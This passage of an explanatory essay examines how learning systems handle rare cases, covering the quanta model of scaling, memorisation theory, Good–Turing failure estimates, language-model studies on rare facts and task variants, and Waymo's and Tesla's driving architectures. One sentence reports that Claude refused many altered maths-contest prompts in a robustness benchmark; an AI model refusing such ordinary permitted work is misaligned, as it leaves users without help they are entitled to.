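Both are power laws, like the scaling laws researchers have measured. The example has s = 1. A smaller s means a heavier tail and slower progress.

Hutter called his learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, since it never generalises from one item to a similar one. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the idea to networks by making three assumptions:

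1. Prediction breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call *quanta*. A network either has a given one or lacks it.
2. Some are more useful than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. Scaling up means getting further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which predictions use them follow a power law.

If every skill takes up the same amount of network, a network ten times as large holds ten times as many. If a network needs 50 examples to learn a skill instead of one, every row of the table needs 50 times as much data, but the step from one row to the next is still a hundredfold. Repeating the same text doesn't help because it creates no new rare skills, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes in its version of the derivation.

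In this model, scaling can teach the network any skill that appears often enough in the training data. But the network learns skills one after another, starting with those the data require most often, and a skill's frequency may have little to do with how much a failure would matter. A system that handled 99.94% of cases would still lack the 5,000th skill, which might be the one that prevents a fatal accident. Repairing skills by hand also brings diminishing returns, since fixing the 101st skill removes 1% of the remaining failures and fixing the 1,001st removes 0.1%.

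### Why learners have to memorise oddities

Hutter's learner is an extreme case because it only memorises, but Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that any accurate learner has to memorise a great deal. He wanted to explain why networks memorise strange and even mislabelled training examples, although standard theory recommends ignoring them and learning only broad patterns.

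Suppose a collection of n photographs contains only one picture of some bird from an unusual angle. The picture may be an outlier that will never recur, or it may belong to a kind that turns up about once in n pictures, in which case remembering its label will help with the next one. A learner can't tell which from one example. In a long-tailed collection, kinds that turn up about once in n pictures together make up a large share of the total, so a learner does better by memorising all the one-off examples, including those that will never recur.

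Feldman gave figures for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, the best learner gets about 15% of new cases wrong. If a learner doesn't fit the one-off examples, its error rate is about seven percentage points higher.

He found some support in privacy research, where developers limit how much any single training example can influence a network. In results he cites, this reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Privacy methods also interfere with training in other ways, so the limit on each example's influence may not explain the whole drop. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how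 well such theorems apply to typical datasets.

If Feldman is right, even a very general learner handles rare cases partly by storing a vast number of particulars, which supports Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content. Compressing a network, or otherwise restricting what it can memorise, should then reduce performance most on rare cases. Memorising can only help with kinds of case that appear in the data at least once.

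### What changes if skills share parts

The estimate of a hundredfold increase for each additional nine of reliability assumes that frequencies follow a power law, that all skills are equally hard, and that cases occur as often in use as in training. Most importantly, it assumes that a network learns each skill separately. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that skills may instead form a hierarchy in which some depend on others.

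Suppose, with invented numbers, that a road situation combines one of 20 obstructions, one of 20 signals and one of 20 conditions of light and weather, making 8,000 equally common combinations. A learner that can handle only the combinations it has seen needs about 37,000 examples to get 99% of new cases right. One that learns the 60 parts and can combine them needs about 110. Supporters of a general method argue that rare cases are rare combinations of common things. If this is true of most rare cases, the figures in the table are far too high.

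There is some evidence that real networks share parts in this way. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites findings that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill, and that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quanta model for leaving such dependencies largely unexplored, and describes earlier work that maps how training on one skill reduces the data needed for another. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by suggesting that memorising rare examples can even help a network handle new combinations.

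Dependence between skills can also change the scaling law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model predicts quite accurately how error falls with network size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps. In the paper's alternative "Domino" model, the number of steps needed for the n-th skill grows only in proportion to n with a common type of training procedure. In the 1/k² example, another nine would then take ten times as much training instead of a hundred times. The paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

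But sharing parts only helps if a combination behaves as its parts suggest. A police officer waving cars through a red light reverses what the light normally means. A learner that has seen many officers and lights, but never the two in conflict, would need to know which takes priority. How hard it is to cover the rare cases depends largely on how many behave as their parts suggest and how many are exceptions like this one, and that can't be worked out from first principles with any of these theories.

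### Tests of the skill model

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on data they had designed to fit it. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles, with the kth most common puzzle appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.4. Each input identified a puzzle and supplied 100 bits, and the network had to determine whether three particular bits, a different trio for each puzzle, contained an odd number of ones. Learning one trio doesn't help with another, so each puzzle required a separate skill. The networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, while the average error fell smoothly along a power law. Error fell faster with training steps than the model predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

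Michaud and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, here not counting those that encode the vocabulary), on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For the six smaller models, average error fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. They left the largest model out of this measurement because it didn't fit. On most tokens, prediction improved at several model sizes rather than in one jump. That could mean that most predictions draw on several skills, or that learning isn't really made up of separate steps, as they had assumed. They called that assumption probably their riskiest.

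They also tried to count skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model had predicted well and grouped them by which parts of the network the predictions seemed to use. One group, for instance, consisted of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, the group sizes should fall off with a slope of about 1.08. The measured slope was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is encouraging but imprecise, since the same method gave 1.1 on the puzzles, where the true slope was 1.4.

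Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, ran a much larger test, with more than 110 training runs, models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They tracked the error on individual tokens during training and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. Typically the error stayed high, dropped over a fairly short period and then levelled off. For a given token, the drop came at about the same time in runs with different random starting points. The error dropped early for many tokens and later for ever fewer, approximately following a power law. From this distribution of learning times, they could reconstruct how fast the average error fell. When they gave more weight to text whose tokens the model was about to learn, the average error fell 11% faster.

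This is good evidence that a smooth average hides many local improvements, but weaker evidence for separate skills. A single S-curve can describe only one main drop, so fitting one will show a single drop even where learning happened in several stages. A token learned late also isn't necessarily rare, since it may depend on a long stretch of earlier text.

Two other results from 2026 show that a power law alone proves little. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers on data with no long tail. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, then generated sequences by moving from point to point, choosing each available link with equal probability. The transformers had to predict the next point. Their error still followed power laws, which fitted better than exponential curves. The exponents were about 1.0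 for model size and 0.75 for data, much steeper than most reported for language. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted data exponents without needing a list of skills. They used how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions closely matched measurements on two collections of text, with no adjustable constants.

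The size of the exponent is also disputed, and forecasts are very sensitive to it. If the list of skills behind language has s = 0.083, a tenfold cut in error needs about a trillion times as many skills. But Barkeshli and colleagues point out that some error is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and that ignoring this can make an exponent look less than half its true size. When they allowed for an error floor, they got a data exponent of around 0.5 for small language models. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the error above the floor takes a hundred times the data. For a network of fixed size, however, the floor also includes error from whatever the network is too small to learn.

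### Can engineers fix failures as they appear?

Case-by-case engineering doesn't require a theory of learning, because engineers can fix each failure as it appears. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that this approach can't handle a long tail of rare cases.

Wentworth imagined a fire insurance company with an income of $2.5 million a month. It sees claims of around $5 million about once a year, $25 million about once a decade, and in general N million dollars about every N^1.5 months. He assumed the tail of this distribution is so heavy that the average monthly claim is infinite, so the company will eventually go broke. In his example, the company then investigates every big fire and prevents that kind from happening again. After a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires, including the yearly and ten-yearly ones. The average loss is still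 infinite because it came from giant fires that haven't happened yet, and the company can no longer use medium-sized fires as warnings.

The conclusion depends on how heavy the tail is. If Wentworth's figures refer to claims of *at least* N million dollars, the average loss is no more than $3 million a month, and preventing every loss up to $25 million would cut it to about $0.6 million. Fixing problems as they came up would then save the company. The average is infinite only if the chance of claims above N million falls no faster than 1/N.

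A commenter objected that real losses have a ceiling. If every building the company covers burned down, the bill might be $10 billion, which by Wentworth's formula would happen once in 83,000 years. With such a limit the average loss is finite, and the commenter calculated that the company would make a profit. Wentworth largely agreed, except about catastrophes that threaten humanity as a whole. He said that long tails are a problem in practice because there are many unrelated *corner cases*, each doing limited damage, and their frequencies add up.

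His example was a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, in which any six can interact to cause a new kind of problem. He put the number of places where something could go wrong at 100^6, or a trillion. If 30% of the car's problems are like this, engineers could spend millions of hours fixing them one at a time without noticeably reducing their number. There are only about 1.2 billion different groups of six, because the trillion includes each group in every possible order, but that is still far too many to fix individually.

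Another commenter replied that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that cars that are safe on 99% of trips fail in more ordinary ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Wentworth thought this only showed that engineers had hardly started on the long tail of rare cases. He added that people have backup rules, such as "don't hit things", which work even when they misidentify an object. Such a rule handles thousands of strange obstacles without anyone listing them, so it is more general than a fix for one case but doesn't require a complete understanding of the scene.

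Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, countered that the big technology companies build extremely complex software by writing buggy programs and fixing the bugs as they appear. Wentworth agreed but said this works because their customers can tolerate bugs. If even one in a hundred bugs at Google or Facebook killed somebody, he wrote, those companies would have been sued out of business years ago. He gave the example of Knight Capital, a large share-trading firm where, in August 2012, someone accidentally connected a test program, which generated random orders, to the real market. Staff fixed the mistake within about 45 minutes, but by then it had ruined the company.

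Shah's considered position was that a product becomes valuable once failures are rare enough for its purpose, and that testing and repair can achieve this in some fields. He also thought that an AI system that generalised well would handle rare cases well, as people do. People who have had a new job explained to them can often do it with few mistakes, or at least know when the risk of error is too high. Such a system would need fewer individual repairs, but his argument assumes the general ability that the other side doubts scaling will provide. Wentworth's argument has a similar gap. It gives reason to prefer methods that cover many cases at once over fixing failures one at a time, but it doesn't show that training a larger network is such a method.

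Much of their disagreement is about how failures are distributed. If failures are spread evenly over a billion kinds, fixing a million kinds removes 0.1% of failures. If the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k², fixing the 100 most common kinds removes 99.4%.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Engineers can estimate from their own records which of these situations they are in. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, crediting the basic idea to his wartime colleague Alan Turing, and statisticians call it the *Good–Turing estimate*:

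chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ failures seen so far

The reason is that a kind with frequency p turns up exactly once in n failures with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives Hutter's formula for the chance of meeting something new, except that the number of examples differs by one. Hutter notes that his model is formally equivalent to one the statistician Anne Chao used in 1981 to estimate the chance of discovering a new species. The estimate also accounts for Feldman's figures. If 17% of the examples are one-offs, about 17% of new cases will be of an unseen kind. Guessing among ten labels gets nine-tenths of those wrong, which gives the 15% error.

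Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has logged 1,000 failures. If the failures follow the 1/k² pattern, about 22 of them will be the only one of their kind, and repairing every known kind should prevent around 98% of future failures, provided the repairs work and break nothing else. If 700 of the 1,000 are one-offs, the same repairs should prevent only about 30%. In Wentworth's case of a billion equally likely interactions, practically all the logged failures would be one-offs, and repairing them would prevent almost no future failures.

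The calculation is simple, but somebody has to decide which failures are of the same kind. A log will contain few one-offs if every incident with traffic cones is filed under "cones", but almost entirely one-offs if incidents are separated by lane, weather and arrangement. A sensible rule is to group two failures together if the same repair would fix both. Under this rule, a better general learner makes the kinds broader and the share of new ones smaller. The estimate also assumes that future failures come from the same mix as past ones, so the old log is a poor guide to driving in a new city, in a first winter or after a major software update. And it counts all failures equally, so the result is the same whether the one-offs are harmless stops or collisions.

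## Controlled tests: how language models handle what was rare in training

The long tail poses two separate problems for a general method. One is rare *facts*, such as the year a small museum opened. No person or program can work out that year by reasoning, so the method can only get it right if it was in the training data and the method retained it. The other is rare *situations*, which the method might handle by reasoning from what it has already learned. For example, anyone who understands the common cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet can decode a 12-place version the first time they see it.

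Researchers have studied both problems by estimating how often something occurred in a model's training data and then testing the model on it.

### Counting documents about a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This is a rough measure. They read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

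BLOOM, a freely available model with 176 billion parameters, was the largest in the main tests. It answered 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained about ten relevant documents and over 55% when it contained about 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered them. People were most accurate on the rarest questions, but they had the source text in front of them. This shows that the answers are easy to look up, but not that they are easy to remember. For a better test, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant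 documents, so those documents were very likely causing the correct answers. Both versions did badly on questions with few relevant documents, and the experiment can't show how much of that was due to rarity.

Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data and estimated that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people. Their introduction gives 10^15 parameters, a thousand times fewer, as an example of the size needed, so the estimate is rough.

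Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in models that connect images with text. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, from goldfish to brushing teeth, appeared in both the picture and the caption of training examples, then tested ten models that match images to text and 24 that generate images. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency improved performance by roughly the same amount. The pattern remained when they took a training set of 200 million examples and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial examples.

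They also collected 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and wormsnakes, and tested 40 recognition models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard image test. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. Scaling was closing the gap, presumably without anyone working on these concepts specifically. Part of the gap may also exist because some rare concepts are harder to recognize. A tropical kingbird, for example, looks much like several other kingbirds, and neither control accounts for this.

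### Rare facts in newer models

Nobody outside the companies can repeat these counts for the leading models, because the training data aren't public. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the number of visits to a Wikipedia page as a rough guide to how common its facts are. It tests 13 models on 2,150 facts and distinguishes facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall.

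A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. The fact counted as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. The questions were worded differently and covered the fact in both directions. For example, the model had to say where the band Oasis played their first show and which band played their first show at that club.

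GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro show where rarity still mattered:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-visited fifth of pages | Least-visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 85% | 63% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 96% | 83% |

The claim that language models fail to learn rare facts is therefore much weaker now, at least for facts in Wikipedia. The estimate of 10^18 parameters also looks far too high, although the two studies used different questions. The claim that models recall rare facts less reliably has held up. Even with reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 17% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 4% of the common ones.

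Rare facts on Wikipedia are a relatively easy test, because developers are likely to train on all of it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested more obscure facts, using 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. For some questions, the model had to name a little-known computer scientist's research field and give one real piece of evidence, such as the title of a paper. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably do this for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

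Across 93 freely available models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li, who works at the company Pine AI, argues that better training can compress a skill, but an arbitrary date takes up the same space however good the training is. However, Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the relationship with size look neater than it is.

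Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automatic system to check whether the references were real. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the results followed

quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula explained 60% of the variation. The terms for model size and amount of literature are added inside the brackets, so a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. In the middle of the curve, a Llama model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher, while ten times as much literature added about 0.08. On those figures, a model ten times larger would score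 about the same on a topic with several hundred times less literature.

Larger models also do better when sources disagree about an obscure fact and a good answer has to include each account. A reader given only one account can't tell from the answer that anything is missing. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave complete answers to 5% of such questions on average, while the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so for 52%.

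### Looking facts up

A model can answer questions about facts it doesn't remember if it can look them up. In *retrieval*, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the question. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right passage from Wikipedia, accuracy rose dramatically, and the models did slightly better on rare facts than on common ones. Supplying three paragraphs found by an ordinary keyword search also helped most with rare facts, even though the search was somewhat worse at finding the right paragraph for those facts.

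Retrieval fits the general-method view well because the same search works for museums, poets and company accounts, and it uses documents that people wrote for other reasons. But it works only if somebody has written the fact down and the system searches when it needs to, which it may not do if the model confidently recalls the wrong year.

Small models also seem to use the passages less well when the subject is unfamiliar. *NanoKnow* (2026) repeated the document count on nanochat, a small model with public training data. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 training documents as when it appeared in one to five. Accuracy still generally rose with frequency when the model had a source text to read. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), adding one training sentence that contained a rare word helped models of about 125 million parameters judge the meaning of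 the rarest words, but made them worse on more common ones. Large models may not have these weaknesses, since models get better at reading passages as they get larger.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This also helps them recall simple facts, though it isn't obvious why, since a simple fact has no steps. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't otherwise recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts it hadn't stored.

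Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested why reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. They replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy still rose from 21% to 26% on one set of factual questions and from 46% to 55% on another, so the extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless. Real reasoning helped more, mostly because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer. It sometimes made these facts up, and its final answer was then more likely to be wrong.

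Training could improve this kind of recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models did 6.9% worse on average without reasoning, but telling them to think step by step improved their results by only 0.8%. The paper suggests that training on mathematics and code hasn't taught models to reason well about what they remember.

Reasoning thus helps a model make better use of the facts it has stored, but can't supply facts it lacks. It should help more in rare situations, where the answer follows from things the model has learned.

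### Rare versions of common tasks

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 puzzles with one definite answer, drawn from eleven tasks. They argued that models trained to predict the next word should do better when the task is common and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the puzzle.

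The cipher that shifts each letter 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than the one that shifts each letter 12 places. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded the 13-place version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the 12-place version, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a likely sentence. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

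A year later, the same researchers tested a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It did almost equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, so the gap found in 2023 was much smaller for o1. For example, it scored 100% at making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. But o1 still did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

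Some of the scores were nearly equal only because the tasks had become too easy. When McCoy and colleagues made alphabetical sorting harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 again did much better at normal than at reverse order. On some tasks, it also wrote far more reasoning text for the rare version than for the common one, even where its accuracy was the same.

These results favour the general-method view more than the results on facts do. Training a model to reason improved its performance on many rare tasks at once, as we would expect from a good general learner. But OpenAI hasn't published which tasks it used to train o1, so outsiders can't rule out that they included ciphers and sorting. Results on the harder versions also suggest that rarity can still affect performance on more demanding work after its effect has disappeared from a test.

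Most real situations are less tidy than ciphers. *CoLoTa* (2025) points out that earlier studies of the long tail mostly tested memory rather than common-sense reasoning about obscure people and things. An early exception, *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023), found that GPT-4 was 21% worse at spotting false statements when the statements were unusual.

Grammar offers a more controlled test, because the rule stays the same while the words change. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and replaced common words with rare ones. In one test of passive sentences, six models' average accuracy fell from 91% with common words to 76% with the rarest. This was one of the larger drops, and the effect varied between kinds of sentence. According to the paper, the effect should not be treated as a pure loss of grammatical knowledge, partly because words differ in which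 constructions they allow. To judge whether an unusual verb can be passive, a model needs information about that verb as well as the rule.

Handling a rare situation on the road can likewise depend on knowing a rare fact, such as the rule that a police officer's signal overrides a red light. Better reasoning can combine known rules, but somebody or something has to supply the exception.

### Familiar problems with small changes

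Researchers can also test for dependence on common material by slightly altering a well-known problem. If a model has learned the method, new numbers or an extra sentence shouldn't affect its accuracy much. In the 2024 GSM-Symbolic tests, when school mathematics problems included one added clause that only seemed relevant, accuracy fell by up to 65%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) lists this result and similar ones, including a drop in accuracy of over 30% on logic problems when the premises were reordered.

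The leading models now do much better on at least some of these tests. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, in 13 ways and gave them to eight models. The frontier models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Downloadable reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some alterations. It is therefore no longer true that language models in general fail when the text of a problem is altered, though many downloadable models still do.

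The drop in accuracy also depends on the type of alteration. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) tested freely available models on altered school problems in Bangla. The best models scored above 85% when only the numbers changed. On an alteration labelled "critical thinking", the models scored between 7% and 32%. In the English test that *GSM-Plus-BN* follows, this alteration removes information needed for the solution, so the correct response is to say that the problem can't be solved. Models that have practised mostly on solvable problems may have little experience of giving that response, and a high score on the original problems doesn't reveal this weakness.

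Other alterations make the problem harder. The rewriting method in *RIDE* (2025), which was designed to raise difficulty, reduced accuracy on contest problems by an average of 21.73% relative to the original score. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly notes that the hard versions in a test called MATH-Perturb aren't equivalent to the originals. A lower score on a harder problem isn't evidence of memorisation. The most informative tests keep the required reasoning the same and change only how familiar the problem looks. The leading models did well on the newest test of that kind.

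### Artificial examples of rare cases

If a case is rare in the training data, developers can also add artificial examples of it. Diagnosis of rare diseases is a good test, because real case reports are scarce. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) compared models trained only on real reports with models trained on both real and artificial ones. The artificial reports helped most for diseases with no real reports in the training data, where accuracy rose by 7.31 percentage points. Among diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, they raised the share with at least one training example from 3.5% to about 33%.

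Artificial text can also train a general model. In *It's All Training* (2026), the French company PleIAs reports that small models trained entirely on such text did better than models trained on filtered web pages with the same amount of computing. This is the developer's own result, and better overall performance doesn't show that the models improved on rare cases. The company also says that the effect of artificial data on knowledge and skills remains poorly understood.

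Artificial data can include rare facts only if the generator has a source for them. Li ran into this problem when writing the obscure questions. Li asked GPT-5 for candidates at different levels of difficulty, but about 82% of them fell into the two easiest grades whatever the prompt asked for. Li had to take most of the harder questions from outside databases. A developer who asks a model for rare training examples could similarly get thousands of new versions of common ones.

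This problem is much smaller for some rare situations. A short program can generate unlimited messages in ciphers with every possible shift, along with the correct answers. A program can also generate combinations of cones, signals and weather, but someone still has to determine the right response when two rules conflict.

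## How self-driving systems are built

A driverless car has to resolve such conflicts in moving traffic, often within a second or two. How well it does this depends partly on what people designed and partly on what the system learned from data.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose a car has to turn left across oncoming traffic. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, described the abilities it needs in an interview that the data company Scale AI published around 2021. They amount to six steps:

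1. Sensing: cameras capture colours and writing, *lidar* measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, and radar measures speeds, even through fog or heavy rain.
2. Localisation: software works out where the car is and where its route goes next.
3. Perception: software turns the raw signals into cars, pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights.
4. Prediction: software estimates what everyone else will do. An oncoming driver may slow down to let the car turn, or may keep going.
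5. Planning: software chooses a path and speed for the next few seconds.
6. Control: software converts that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

The system then repeats all this many times a second.

A *modular system* has a separately built part for each of these jobs, and engineers define what each part passes to the next. Perception might send planning a box labelled "pedestrian", with a position and a speed. If the car then brakes for no reason, engineers can check the box to see whether perception or planning was at fault. But planning can't take into account that the pedestrian is staring at a phone unless engineers included that in what perception passes on. An *end-to-end system* is a single network that turns raw sensor data directly into driving actions, and training determines what information gets through.

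### From many models to few

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, before deep learning took off. Dolgov said that machine learning was at first used mainly for perception, and people labelled the examples. Convolutional networks brought a big improvement around 2013, and learned models later spread to prediction and planning. Waymo also began to label recordings with powerful models that are too slow to run in a moving car.

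Prediction illustrates why learned models replaced rules. Each driver's actions depend on what the others do, so the number of possibilities grows rapidly as cars are added. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons*, explained how Waymo's researchers handled this with a transformer, the design behind language models. The network predicts small movements, such as "turn 5 degrees left", much as a language model predicts words. It learned from recordings of human drivers and picked up habits that no driving manual describes. When Lee wrote, though, Waymo still used conventional code to divide the scene into objects and calculate a box around each one.

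Waymo's August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the older design as "modular spaghetti". The industry had one model to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to notice when a light turned green, and this became impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models, which can learn from the data what is relevant instead of relying on people's "brittle" assumptions. Sutton gave much the same advice in 2019. The advice carries some weight coming from Waymo because the company had spent years on the older approach.

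### Waymo's present design

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a *foundation model*, a large model that the company trains on broad data and then adapts to several jobs. It has three main components:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. It outputs a list of objects, along with *embeddings*, which are strings of numbers whose meaning the network works out for itself during training.
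- The driving VLM is a vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the next lane is clear, this component can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
- The world decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do, and generates possible paths for the car.

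Waymo adapts this model into three large "teachers": a Driver, a Simulator that creates artificial traffic, and a Critic that looks for bad driving. All three are too big for everyday use, so Waymo trains smaller "students" to imitate them, a process called *distillation*. The student Driver runs in the car.

During training, an error in the final path can lead to corrections in every earlier component, including the one that reads the sensors. In this sense Waymo's model is end-to-end too. Unlike a pure end-to-end system, it also outputs objects and lanes, which engineers and other software can check.

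A separate validation layer in the car checks each path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Like Wentworth's backup rule "don't hit things", this layer covers more than one edge case. But a collision check alone wouldn't keep a car out of a closed, empty freeway lane, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in 2026.

Waymo uses two feedback loops to improve the Driver. One trains it in simulation by reinforcement learning. In the other, the Critic flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo generates a better response to the same situation and adds it to the training data. Waymo tests the retrained Driver in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. The company says the automation frees its engineers to work on the most complex edge cases.

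Dolgov's examples of the rare cases this process collects include people dressed as dinosaurs at Halloween and a drunk cyclist with a stop sign on his back. Waymo simulates many variations of each one. He didn't count construction zones among these rare cases because cars encounter them fairly regularly. Five years later, Waymo had to issue a recall over construction zones, so a familiar kind of situation can still contain many rare variations.

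Waymo says a good Critic stops the Driver from "grading its own homework", but the Driver, Critic and Simulator all come from the same foundation model, which may be a weakness. If that model misinterprets some arrangement of cones, the Driver may make a mistake that the Critic doesn't flag. Rider complaints and human expert reviews provide a more independent check.

### One network from camera to steering

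Tesla went further towards a single network. In his *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote* (2023), the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, still covered occupied space, lanes and objects as separate topics. Tesla switched to an end-to-end network with version 12 of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). In a later talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy presented an end-to-end foundation model.

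Elluswamy explained the reasons in a post reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. "Codifying human values is incredibly difficult," he wrote. "It is easier to learn them from data." He also argued that there is no clear boundary between perception, prediction and planning, so any interface people design between them will be somewhat arbitrary. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his claim that the network learns subtle value judgements, such as whether to drive around a puddle. Human drivers make such trade-offs all the time without a rule. A programmer could write one for puddles, but it would have to specify how deep the puddle must be and how far the car may leave its lane to avoid it.

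When a self-driving system has no written rules, engineers correct its mistakes mainly by changing the training data. Tesla's customers drive millions of cars with cameras, and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, compared learning from them to "living millions of lives simultaneously". Elluswamy's 2023 talk covered automatic labelling of recordings from these cars. After a failure, engineers could search the recordings for similar scenes, label them and retrain the network. Moments when the supervising driver takes over are also useful, because the system probably failed there.

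Retraining one network can also change behaviour that was fine before. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* says new versions of FSD often improve overall but get worse in some ways. Engineers therefore have to retest the whole system even if they only wanted to fix one thing.

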